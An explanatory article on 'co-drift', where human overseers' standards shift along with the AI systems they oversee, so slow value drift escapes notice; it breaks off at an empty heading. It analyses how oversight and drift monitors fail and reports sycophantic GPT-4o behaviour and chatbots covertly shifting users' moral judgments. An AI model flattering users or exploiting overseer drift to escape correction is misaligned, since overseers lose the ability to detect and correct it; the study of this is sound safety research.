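# Co-drift of human overseers and the AI systems they oversee

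## What co-drift is and why gradual change is expected to give warning

Co-drift is the gradual shift of people and AI systems in the same direction through their contact with each other. People who use, rate and supervise AI systems may change their standards as they do so, and developers then train later versions on those people's judgments. If both shift together, the people overseeing the AI may notice little or no change in it. This matters for AI safety because developers often rely on people to notice slow changes before the changes cause serious damage.

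In an imaginary case, a claims team at an insurance company has used the same AI assistant for two years to draft letters to customers. In the first months, the team leader sent back any draft that announced a decision without mentioning a policy clause that might support the opposite decision. The vendor has since updated the assistant many times. Its drafts have become shorter and smoother, and they mention such clauses less often. The team leader has got used to the change and now approves letters they would have rejected at the start. When asked whether the assistant has got worse, the team leader sincerely says it is about as good as ever.

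Drift means gradual change in the values, standards or judgments of a person or an AI system. *Boosting metacognition in entangled human-AI interaction to navigate cognitive-behavioral drift* (2026) uses the word in much the same way, for a gradual and often unnoticed shift towards a state that the system would not normally reach on its own. Its example is a person who starts by exploring arguments with an AI and ends up posting AI-supported political claims without checking them. An overseer is anyone whose judgment serves to check or correct an AI, such as a user who rates answers, a paid rater, an operator who approves actions, a developer or a regulator. The baseline is the standard against which someone measures change, and it is fixed if interaction with the AI cannot move it. The text of the insurance policy is a fixed baseline, but the team leader's feel for a good letter can shift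 through working with the AI.

Co-drift is when an overseer and an AI drift in the same direction through their interaction, so that the gap between them understates how far each has moved. If a new law had required insurers to write shorter letters, the assistant and the team leader might both have changed without influencing each other, which would not be co-drift. Co-drift is also not necessarily harmful. The old caveats may have confused customers, and the team may have learned something.

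### How a deployed AI changes

A language model's behaviour depends on the text it receives and on its parameters, which are numbers set during training. Both can change after release while the product's name stays the same.

Developers change the parameters by retraining. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within its first year in ChatGPT. One update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so existing users' reactions helped shape the model's next version.

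Some developers run this cycle almost continuously, a practice known as continual learning. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model that the company retrains on its users' interactions, producing a new checkpoint (a saved copy of the parameters) every five hours. Cursor uses real people instead of simulated ones because the person directing the model is much harder to simulate than a computer. This makes the overseer part of the training environment.

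Stored memory can change a model's behaviour without changing its parameters. The product keeps notes from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones, so two people using the same checkpoint can see different behaviour. OpenAI saw cases in which memory made flattery of the user worse, but had no evidence that it does so broadly.

These changes can affect which values a model prioritizes. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) compared the oldest and newest versions in six model families. The weight on autonomy fell in five of the six, the weight on equity rose in five, and the weight on safety rose in four. Such a comparison cannot distinguish the changes developers intended from those they did not.

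### Preference training

Human judgments get into a model through training. Developers start with a base model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They then apply preference training, which uses people's ratings of outputs or choices between them. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) divides into two stages: learning what people prefer from their comparisons of answers, and training the AI to optimise those learned preferences.

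In the first stage a rater sees two answers, A and B, to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use many such choices to fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score r. A standard assumption links scores to choices:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give each answer a 50 per cent chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises A's chance to about 73 per cent. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. In the second stage, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

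The scores therefore describe a particular group of people at a particular time. Suppose raters choose a letter with caveats over a smooth one 73 per cent of the time, so the reward model scores the letter with caveats one point higher. Two years later, raters who have grown used to smooth letters choose the one with caveats only 27 per cent of the time. A reward model fitted to the new choices scores it one point lower, and training now pushes the assistant to drop the caveats. Someone looking only at the choices can't tell whether the letters have improved or the raters have changed.

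Keeping the old ratings has its own problems. *Moral Change or Noise?* criticises systems that rely on a fixed record of preferences, because people's later decisions may not match it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that such systems, if widely used, could keep people holding values that society would otherwise have abandoned. New ratings avoid this, but they reflect any influence the previous version of the model had on its raters, and some training objectives may even reward a model for changing its raters.

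### The argument from gradualness

People working on AI safety often favour gradual change. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* prefers a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), its term for AI systems generally smarter than humans, over a sudden one. It argues that this gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening, adapt and regulate. According to *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump that people could only practise for, and at first held back its GPT-2 model out of caution. It now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and believes that releasing each one teaches developers how to make the next one safe.

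Applied to an AI's values, the argument has four premises:

1. Change is slow. The AI's values move in small steps over months or years.
2. People see the change.
3. People who see it object.
4. Enough time remains after the objection to correct the system before it does serious harm.

If all four hold, slow drift is much safer than sudden failure, which may do its damage before anyone can react.

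Whether people notice a change depends on what they compare the AI with. When the team leader compares this month's letters with last month's, a slow change will almost certainly go unnoticed. Only someone who judges today's letters by the standard of two years ago can see the whole change, and the team leader no longer has that standard. So the claim that people notice slow change assumes that their standard hasn't changed.

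Objecting to a change extends the same assumption to the overseer's preferences. An overseer with a perfect memory may know that the assistant has stopped mentioning doubtful clauses, and be glad of it. Comparing old and new letters side by side would not help, because this overseer would pick the new one.

Gradual change also has a drawback that the four premises leave out. During the months people have to react, they are also in contact with the AI and its output, and the standard by which they judge it can shift. OpenAI says one benefit of a gradual transition is that it allows "society and AI to co-evolve", and OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* makes the same point. Some of that co-evolution is surely good. But as a society adapts to its AI systems, its standard for judging them changes too, and the argument from gradualness holds only if that standard stays fixed.

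The GPT-4o update that used thumbs-up data is probably the best public test of how this kind of warning works. OpenAI finished the rollout on 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. Within two days the company saw that something was wrong, and it began a full rollback on 28 April. Noticing and correcting seem to have worked here, but the change was sudden, and users could compare the assistant with the one they had used a week earlier. If the same shift had happened in fifty small steps over two years, they would not have seen such a contrast.

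The events before the launch are less reassuring. OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were experienced designers who knew the Model Spec, OpenAI's written specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI went with the users' approval and later called that the wrong decision. This could happen without anyone drifting, because ordinary users' approval was a poor warning signal from the start. The objection came from people who had their own standard for judging the model.

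Even researchers who worry about slow change tend to treat the overseer as unchanging. *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, by Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, examines the hypothesis that an AI system that starts out aligned with the values its developers intend will lose that alignment after enough modifications, including changes to its long-term memory. In the paper's scenario, developers correct the drift they can see, and the drift that remains is the kind that AI systems conceal. One of the paper's simulations follows 10,000 agents. At each step some aligned agents become misaligned, and the simulation replaces those whose misalignment is detectable with aligned ones. Fast drifters disappear early, so alignment declines only with the logarithm of the number of steps, although the pace depends heavily on how many slow drifters the population contains at the start. An agent's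 detectability never changes, so whatever would have alarmed an overseer at the first step would still do so at the thousandth.

A second toy model drops that restriction, but only for a software detector, whose bias can change during training. Each time the detector reports misalignment, training makes the AI a little more aligned and the detector a little less reliable. Eventually the detector overstates alignment, and real misalignment builds up undetected. The mechanism is not a human one, but co-drift would also produce reassuring readings from an instrument that has drifted. Clymer and colleagues think their hypothesis is probably false for the AI agents of the time, and they see reasons why drift could stay slow enough to manage.

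### Who has raised the worry

AI safety researchers have discussed a broader form of the problem since at least 2018. The discussion began with an analogy to machine-learning systems, which often fail on inputs unlike their training data and on inputs designed to fool them. Human values may have the same weakness. An AI that sincerely tries to help could put people in situations their values never prepared them for, or produce moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. Other AI systems might do these things on purpose. Telling manipulation from useful information, as a defender must, is much harder than testing whether a person has adopted the view an attacker wants.

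Some researchers thought the analogy was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is beyond what their intuitions can handle. Defenders of the analogy replied that reasoning and intuition can go wrong together, as when people argue themselves into what they already want. Others accepted the problem but thought it less urgent than getting AI systems to try to do what their operators want. Another proposal was to let AI systems learn from people in safe and familiar surroundings, and to disregard the changed values of everyone else. Critics preferred the judgment of people who live with the consequences. The researchers discussed values going bad more than whether anyone would notice.

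In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well largely because they need human labour and thought, and that people could lose their influence step by step as AI replaces both. Asked whether people would notice and coordinate to stop this, they answer "Not necessarily", because pressure in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers, for example, can use their growing power to shape policy and public opinion, which brings them more power still. This is mainly an argument about the fourth premise, since people might see the change, dislike it and still be unable to correct it.

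Kulveit and colleagues come closer to co-drift in two remarks elsewhere in the paper. They note that culture shapes what people want as well as reflecting it, and that "we lack external reference points" for many of the systems they would like to measure. If AI comes to produce much of a culture, and that culture shapes the preferences by which people judge AI, the overseers' standard changes along with the AI they oversee. Kulveit and colleagues do not think this makes judgment impossible, since one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare.

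More recent work deals with the interaction itself. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that alignment research has no settled account of how human evaluation should develop during sustained contact with a system that is also adapting. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) examines one user interacting with one system, and predicts that correction may fail and so may checking one system against another. It relies on observation and reasoning without controlled experiments, so its predictions still need to be tested.

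### Three claims that need separate evidence

Discussions of co-drift often run together the claims that people change, that they change in the AI's direction, and that the change removes warning.

The claim that people change is the easiest to support. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two waves, and the researchers fitted an AI evaluator to the first wave's ratings. The AI ideas newly selected for the second wave scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, so they seemed to be better. But the score of one human-written idea, which appeared unchanged in both waves, rose by 0.44 points. After correction for that rise, the AI ideas showed no detectable gain (estimate −0.16, 95 per cent interval −0.77 to 0.45). A single repeated item is weak evidence of how much the raters' standards changed. The result also does not show that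 AI caused the change, since standards can shift for many other reasons.

A claim about direction also needs a measurement of where the AI stands and evidence that people with more exposure move towards it. People could instead move away. A team that has caught its assistant in several bad mistakes may become stricter, and the gap between team and assistant would then overstate any decline in the assistant. The falling weight on autonomy across model families would be evidence of co-drift only if the models' users also came to care less about autonomy, and did so because of the models.

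Overseers whose standards drift towards the AI's behaviour may still notice the change. If the team leader's standard has slipped half as far as the letters have, a gap remains, and the leader may still complain, though later. A colleague who joined last week may object at once. Warning disappears only if the overseers who matter have moved nearly as far as the AI, and anyone who has not moved lacks either a say in the matter or any record of the earlier letters.

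## What an observer who is also changing can still detect

An overseer cannot read an AI's values directly. They can only notice how far its behaviour is from what they now find acceptable. If A is the AI's position and H is the overseer's standard, the overseer sees only the gap

G = A − H

and objects once the gap reaches some threshold T.

Two small models with invented numbers illustrate what happens when H moves as well. They put all of an AI's values on a single line and assume that the overseer perceives the gap exactly. The insurance assistant's first letters and the team leader's original standard both sit at 0. Higher numbers mean letters that omit more of the clauses that might help the customer.

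### When the human standard moves at a constant speed

Suppose the assistant moves 2 points a month and the team leader objects at a gap of 10. If the team leader's standard stays at 0, the team leader objects after 5 months, when the assistant is 10 points from where it started. If the standard moves 1.5 points a month in the same direction, the gap grows by only half a point a month. The team leader then objects after 20 months, when the assistant is at 40 and the standard is at 30. In both cases the team leader sees a gap of 10 and can't tell from the gap alone which of the two happened.

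In general, let the AI move at speed v and the human at speed h. The gap grows at v − h and reaches the threshold after T/(v − h) months. By then the AI has moved

distance at the alarm = T / (1 − k), where k = h/v.

With a threshold of 10 and an AI that moves 2 points a month, this gives:

| k (human speed over AI speed) | Months until the alarm | AI's distance at the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
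| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.9 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | no alarm | no alarm |

The negative value describes a team that gets stricter after catching the assistant in mistakes, and so objects early. At the other end, where the overseer changes almost as fast as the AI, small differences in speed matter a great deal. An overseer who follows at half the AI's speed objects at 20 points, but one who follows at nine-tenths of its speed objects only at 100.

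The distance the assistant drifts before the overseer objects depends on the ratio of their speeds, not on how fast either one moves. If both speeds halve, the overseer objects after 40 months instead of 20, but the assistant has still drifted 40 points from where it started. The extra time may be useful if someone else is watching.

### When the human standard follows what the overseer sees

A fixed ratio is probably too simple, because people get used to what is in front of them. In a second model the overseer's standard closes a fraction r of the remaining gap each month. The gap then changes at the rate

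dG/dt = v − rG,

and if it starts at zero it follows

G(t) = (v/r)(1 − e^(−rt)).

The AI's movement widens the gap G by v a month, and the overseer's adaptation narrows it by rG a month. The adaptation grows with the gap until it cancels out the AI's movement at G = v/r. From then on, the overseer's standard moves as fast as the AI and the gap stays the same.

If r = 0.1 a month and the threshold T is 10 points, an assistant that drifts at v = 0.8 points a month produces a gap that levels off at v/r = 8 points. After five years the assistant has moved 48 points and the team leader's standard has moved 40, so the team leader has never had cause to object. The team leader flags drift only if v/r exceeds T, and so never flags drift slower than r × T, here 1 point a month, however long it continues.

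Contrary to the argument from gradualness, slower drift is harder to detect for an overseer like the one in this model. An assistant that drifts 1.6 points a month sets off the alarm after about ten months, when it has moved 16 points. If the vendor halves the pace to 0.8 points a month out of caution, the alarm never goes off.

The assistant drifts 8 points in ten months, so a steady gap of 8 points means the team leader is in effect comparing today's letters with those of ten months ago. Engineers who monitor data streams for drift also have to choose what to compare current data with. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) implements two versions of a detector, one that uses the recent past and one that uses a fixed set collected before any drift. According to *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), small windows of data are better at catching sudden drift but may miss gradual change.

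The conclusion depends on the overseer adapting completely. Suppose the team leader's standard also moves back towards its original position each month, by a fiftieth of the remaining distance. With drift of 0.8 points a month, the gap no longer levels off, and the team leader objects after about 34 months, when the assistant has drifted 27 points. Even a weak pull towards the old standard is therefore enough to produce an objection, though a late one. Experiments are needed to find out how quickly and how fully real people adapt.

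### Standards that kept pace with the models

Votes on AI answers show something like the levelled-off gap. On the public website Chatbot Arena, visitors write a prompt, receive answers from two anonymous models, and vote for the better answer, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed about 1.26 million of these votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions were fixed. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1 per cent. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that were often compared in both years.

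Meanwhile the models on the site got much better. A typical model from August 2024 would be expected to score about 78 per cent against a typical one from May 2023. Yet the share of all votes that were "both are bad" was 19.4 per cent at the start and 20.6 per cent at the end. Someone who watched only that figure would have missed both the improvement in the models and the rise in the voters' standards.

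These voters became stricter about how good an answer had to be, so the result doesn't show people coming to accept worse values. The evidence is also observational. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase in strictness to the voters because measured changes in prompts, models and the website did not account for it. Still, the same voters grew harsher over time, and people who arrived later were harsher from their first recorded vote. The newcomers' standards must have come from somewhere other than their earlier votes on the site, perhaps from using AI elsewhere. This is a problem for anyone who relies on newcomers for a fresh view, because a colleague who joined the claims team last week may have spent two years reading letters from a similar assistant.

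### Which side has moved?

Once a gap appears, the overseer still has to work out what caused it. A gap of 10 could mean that the assistant has moved 10 points, that the team leader has moved 10 points the other way, or that both have moved by different amounts. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes this problem for companies that use one AI model to score the output of another. When the scores fall, the product may have got worse or the scoring model may have changed. A team that guesses wrong may withdraw a working product or leave a faulty one in use. Li proposes having the scoring model repeatedly rate a fixed set of human-labelled examples.

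Metrologists had a version of this problem for more than a century. Until 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one platinum-iridium cylinder, the International Prototype Kilogram. *Kilogram*, a page by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the prototype's mass was therefore exactly one kilogram even if it gained or lost material. Over about a hundred years, most of its official copies gained around 50 micrograms relative to it. The copies might have become heavier or the prototype lighter, and NIST thinks a combination of the two is most likely, but weighing them against each other could not settle which had changed.

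The United States checked its national kilogram, K20, against other cylinders, chiefly one called K4. Kubarych and Abbott (2014), in *The Dissemination of Mass in the United States*, report that when the BIPM recalibrated them in 2010 and 2011, K20 came out 45 micrograms heavier than in 1999 and K4 53 micrograms heavier. NIST's own checks had missed this because the two cylinders had changed by nearly the same amount in the same direction. Nobody could tell when the change had happened, so NIST could not correct the calibrations it had done in the meantime.

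The outside check was also inaccurate, because the BIPM calibrated other countries' kilograms with working standards that had lost mass. It discovered the loss in 2014, when it compared them with the prototype itself, which it very rarely used. The CIPM (2015), the international committee that supervises the bureau, put the resulting change in the BIPM's unit at 35 micrograms over 22 years and noted that the BIPM would update certificates issued from 2003 to 2013. The American recalibrations of 2010 and 2011 fall within those years, so part of the mass that K20 and K4 seemed to have gained was probably due to error in the working standards.

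National laboratories had agreed well with one another throughout. BIPM's *CCM.M-K4 Final Report* (2014) presented their agreement as a demonstration that mass measurement was uniform around the world. Measurement was uniform, but the laboratories all got their unit from the BIPM, and their average differed from the BIPM's value by only about 10 micrograms. For the same reason, agreement among raters who have all used the same assistant is weak evidence.

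Since 20 May 2019 the kilogram has been defined by a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, so the mass of the old prototype can now be measured. Laboratories determine mass with methods that do not depend on the prototype, such as weighing an object against a known electromagnetic force or working out the mass of the atoms in a silicon sphere. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2026) sets the value in use since March 2026, which puts the prototype 12 micrograms below one kilogram. The uncertainty is 20 micrograms, so the prototype may not be off at all. Overseers have no comparable constant for judging whether a letter to a customer is fair.

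### What stays visible

An overseer who adapts can still detect sudden jumps. With r = 0.1 and a threshold of 10, a jump of 12 points sets off the alarm at once, while the same change spread evenly over a year never opens a gap larger than 7. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a sudden jump. If the AI stays where it is after the jump, though, the gap falls below 10 again in less than two months. If an organisation takes three months to review complaints, the people who made them may no longer mind by then.

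Side-by-side comparison also still works after some kinds of human change. In 2024, Arena voters rejected both answers more and more often, but when they chose one, they picked the stronger model's answer as often at the end of the period as at the start. This is consistent with voters raising their standard for an acceptable answer while largely keeping their criteria for which answer is better. If those criteria also change, as they have for a team leader who now prefers smooth letters, comparison stops helping.

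People with different exposure to the assistant may disagree, and their disagreement is a sign of movement. Suppose a colleague sees fewer of the assistant's letters and adapts at half the team leader's rate. If the assistant drifts 0.8 points a month, the team leader never objects, but the colleague does after about 20 months, when the assistant has drifted 16 points. *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) describes how the BIPM now applies a similar principle to its standards. It uses six throughout the year, another three once a year, and another three once every five years, so that the rarely used ones can reveal changes that handling has caused in the others.

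A disagreement between colleagues is harder to interpret than a discrepancy between cylinders. The colleagues may have started with different standards, and the one with less exposure may know less about the work. Someone also has to hear the objection and take it seriously. Choosing comparison groups in advance can address some of these problems.

Factual errors are probably the most dependable signal. If the assistant tells a customer that the policy pays 500 euros when it pays 800, the figure is wrong no matter how the team leader's standards have changed.

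### Factual tasks and tasks where judgment is the standard

In a factual task, the overseer can check the AI's work against something other than their own standard, such as a program's tests or the policy that a payment should match. Drift can still make people less likely to check, and some errors are discovered late or never, as when a customer accepts a wrongly refused claim. But anyone who does check, including someone who has worked with the AI for years, can find the error.

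The only measure of whether a letter is fair to the customer is what people judge to be fair, so if their judgment has shifted, examining the letter won't reveal the change. The same is true of much of what developers ask raters to assess, such as whether an answer is kind enough, too cautious or suitably balanced.

Many tasks contain both kinds of question. The insurer can count how many letters mention a clause that might support the opposite decision. If the figure falls from 60 per cent to 20 per cent in two years, the team knows that the assistant's letters have changed, without relying on anyone's memory. The team must still judge whether the letters have become worse, and the count does not help a team leader who sees the change but no longer minds it.

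### The noise a detector has to beat

The overseer in both models perceives the gap exactly and applies a steady threshold. Real judgments vary from one day to the next, even when nobody is trying to influence them. *Moral Change or Noise?* measured this variation in judgments about which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, a question with no factual answer. The descriptions gave eight features of each patient, including years on the waiting list, the chance of rejecting the kidney, and past violent crimes. Medicine can estimate the chance of rejection, but people have to decide how much a past crime should count.

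The study analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, usually about two days apart. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people would not recognise them. On average, people changed their answer to the same comparison 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They did so least when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and more often when the case for each was more evenly balanced. The researchers also fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, although the relationship was weak.

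The participants were members of the public making imaginary decisions over a couple of weeks, so the figures may not carry over to professionals or to longer periods. But they suggest how easily one could mistake noise for drift. A claims handler who answers 15 per cent of test questions differently in June than in January may not have drifted at all. Small shifts are hardest to detect in hard cases, where an overseer's judgment is most needed.

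Averaging ratings over many people makes smaller changes detectable. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, one scientist's rating of the repeated research idea had to change by about 4.4 points out of 10 to stand out from that person's ordinary variation. The average of all 63 scientists had to change by just under 0.6 points, so the observed rise of 0.44 was too small to stand out. However, averaging removes only the variation that differs from person to person, so if all 63 scientists drift together, their average drifts too.

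Checking more often can cause more false alarms. Li tested a common practice in which a team compares a scoring model with human labels and reruns a standard statistical test whenever a new result arrives. Each test allows a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, but the chances add up over repeated tests. Of the runs in which nothing had changed, 75 per cent still produced an alarm. Li's alternative uses statistics designed for continuous checking, which keep the total chance of a false alarm under a set limit.

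A human overseer who wants fewer false alarms will usually wait for a larger gap before raising an alarm, which lets the AI drift further or faster undetected. In the model where the overseer follows at three-quarters of the AI's speed, each extra point of threshold lets the AI move another four points before the alarm. In the model where the overseer adapts by a tenth of the gap each month, raising the threshold from 10 to 15 increases the fastest drift that never sets off an alarm from 1 point a month to 1.5.

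## How conversations with AI change people's judgments

How late an overseer objects depends on how quickly and fully they adapt to the AI. Psychologists have measured three kinds of change in people. Their beliefs can change, such as whether they think a customer's policy covers a claim. Their moral standards can change, such as how bad they think it is to leave out a clause that would help the customer. They can also come to prefer the AI to a colleague or another adviser.

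A change in moral standards is the most likely of these to keep an overseer from noticing a problem, because it changes H, the overseer's standard. A false belief can also hide a problem, but anyone who checks the facts can correct it. Preference for the AI doesn't change H, but it is indirectly dangerous because an overseer who prefers the AI will probably spend more time with it and less with people who might disagree with it.

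### Learning from an AI, right or wrong

The clearest evidence that people absorb an AI's bias comes from a task with no moral content. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed 50 people sets of twelve faces and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad and half were happy, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time, a small bias that shrank after their first answers.

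The researchers trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. On new displays it answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time. When they trained the same network on the correct answers, it was 96 per cent accurate, so the bias came from the human data. People's answers were also inconsistent, and when a network can't predict an answer from the faces, it makes fewer errors by favouring the more common one. In an extreme test, the labels were random but 53 per cent were "more sad", and the network gave that answer every time.

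Next, 50 new people worked with the biased network. On each of 300 displays they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. They changed it in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed. More importantly, their first answers, which they gave before seeing the network's, also shifted. These were "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before they worked with the network and 61.4 per cent of the time in the last block. That increase closed about three-quarters of the gap between their starting rate and the network's.

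A parallel experiment replaced the network with people, who saw the first group's answers and then judged new displays. They answered "more sad" 55 per cent of the time, so they passed the bias on without clearly enlarging it. The next group, who worked with their answers, showed no detectable increase in bias. Glickman and Sharot also told some participants that the network was a person, and others that the human answers came from an AI, to find out whether the AI's answers or its reputation made the difference.

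| Source of the answers | What participants were told | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| AI | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | People | no detectable rise | no detectable rise |

Both the answers and the label contributed. Ordinary human answers became more influential when people thought an AI had produced them.

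Glickman and Sharot's experiments involved 1,401 people, and the size of the effect varied widely between tasks. In one task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going right, alongside an algorithm that overstated the figure by 25 points. After five blocks of working only with this algorithm, people came to overstate the figure by about 5 points themselves. They adopted a fifth of the algorithm's bias, compared with three-quarters in the task with faces, so there is no single rate of adaptation to use in a model of an overseer.

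The same kind of learning can improve judgment. When the algorithm for the dots was accurate, people's own estimates, again made before they saw its answer on each trial, became more accurate. *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) reports that a biased AI can reverse people's stereotypes as well as strengthen them. An overseer who has moved towards an AI may therefore have become a better judge. Researchers can tell whether people's judgments of dots and faces have improved because they know the right answers.

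People can also pick up opinions from an AI that is only helping them write. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 2,582 people. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some had an autocomplete tool whose suggestions favoured the tests. Afterwards, their opinions were nearly half a point closer to the position the tool favoured, on a five-point scale, than those of people who wrote without help. Reading the same arguments as a list had a weaker effect. Opinions also shifted among the people with the tool who accepted none of its suggestions, about 30 per cent of that group.

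The second experiment measured opinions weeks before the writing task, so the researchers could compare each participant's views before and after it. The 1,097 participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Users of the biased tool moved towards its position, while the control group's opinions did not change. Opinions on such subjects mix beliefs with values, so the reported shifts could be changes in either. Someone may turn against the death penalty because they have changed their mind about whether it deters crime, or about whether the state should ever kill.

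### Moving moral standards

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested moral standards more directly. The study recruited 53 people, with an average age of about 23, through the University of Hong Kong. They used a nine-point scale to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who had performed poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the cases with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept the conversation off morality. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if the participant's rating was above the scale's midpoint, and for strictness if it was below.

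Average ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0 right after the conversation and was 6.8 two weeks later, among the 47 people who returned. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, though only 26 people contributed to that comparison. Average ratings in the control cases hardly changed. The conversations had little consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the acts.

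This kind of change would matter most for oversight, because the participants changed their judgment of how bad something is. But the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something a second time. The control averages can't rule out this explanation, because they combine high and low ratings, whose movements could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses excluded it, but an experiment that randomly assigned the direction of persuasion would be more convincing.

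A chatbot can affect people's moral judgment without being told to persuade them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. Eleven widely used models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 posts by people whom readers of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of cases.

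Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. After eight rounds, those whose model endorsed them rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale than those whose model criticised them, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments with imaginary conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent of those the model had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those it had endorsed.

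The study compared approval with disapproval, so it does not show how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. A neutral reply would have helped separate the two effects, but people in the study often took neutral replies as approval.

Sycophancy moves people further towards the view they already hold, so it also doesn't fit the picture of an overseer who follows an AI in one direction. It could still weaken oversight. Suppose a customer complains about a letter that the insurance team leader approved, and the team leader asks the assistant whether the letter was fair. If the assistant takes the team leader's side, the team leader may become more certain that approving the letter was right and less willing to correct it.

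### Coming to prefer the AI

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality than critical ones. In two of the experiments, they were also 13 per cent more inclined to return to the sycophantic model with similar questions.

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, examined such preferences over a longer period, in a trial run with OpenAI. They asked people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they liked, and analysed the 981 people who met the trial's requirements. The share who would choose an AI for talking about personal issues rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent. The share who would choose a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. (People could choose both.)

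The change depended on what people talked about. The share choosing AI rose from 31.6 to 43.2 per cent among those assigned personal topics and from 24.9 to 34.4 per cent among those who chose their own. It barely changed among those assigned non-personal topics, going from 20.2 to 19.0 per cent. Daily contact alone therefore did not make people prefer AI for personal matters. A claims team that uses its AI assistant only to write letters might not come to prefer it as a confidant, even after long use.

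These figures call for some caution. The trial enrolled 2,539 people, but the researchers excluded most of them, largely for missing tasks or surveys or for using the chatbot too little. Those who remained may have liked the chatbot more than those who were excluded. The groups also differed before the conversations began, although Shi and colleagues adjusted for this. Finally, the trial measured what people said they would choose, which may differ from what they do when they are upset and a friend is available.

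Shorter experiments by the same researchers support the finding. The researchers asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their preference. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a stranger. Preference for the AI also rose among people who had originally wanted a human.

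A preference for AI does not necessarily damage people's relationships. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. They found no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike reported a greater impact on their relationships, but this measure counted both helpful and harmful effects, and those participants may have differed from the rest in many other ways. The trial is evidence against the worry that chatbots harm relationships, but it did not test moral standards, so it leaves open whether conversations with AI change the standards of human overseers.

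### Whether people notice

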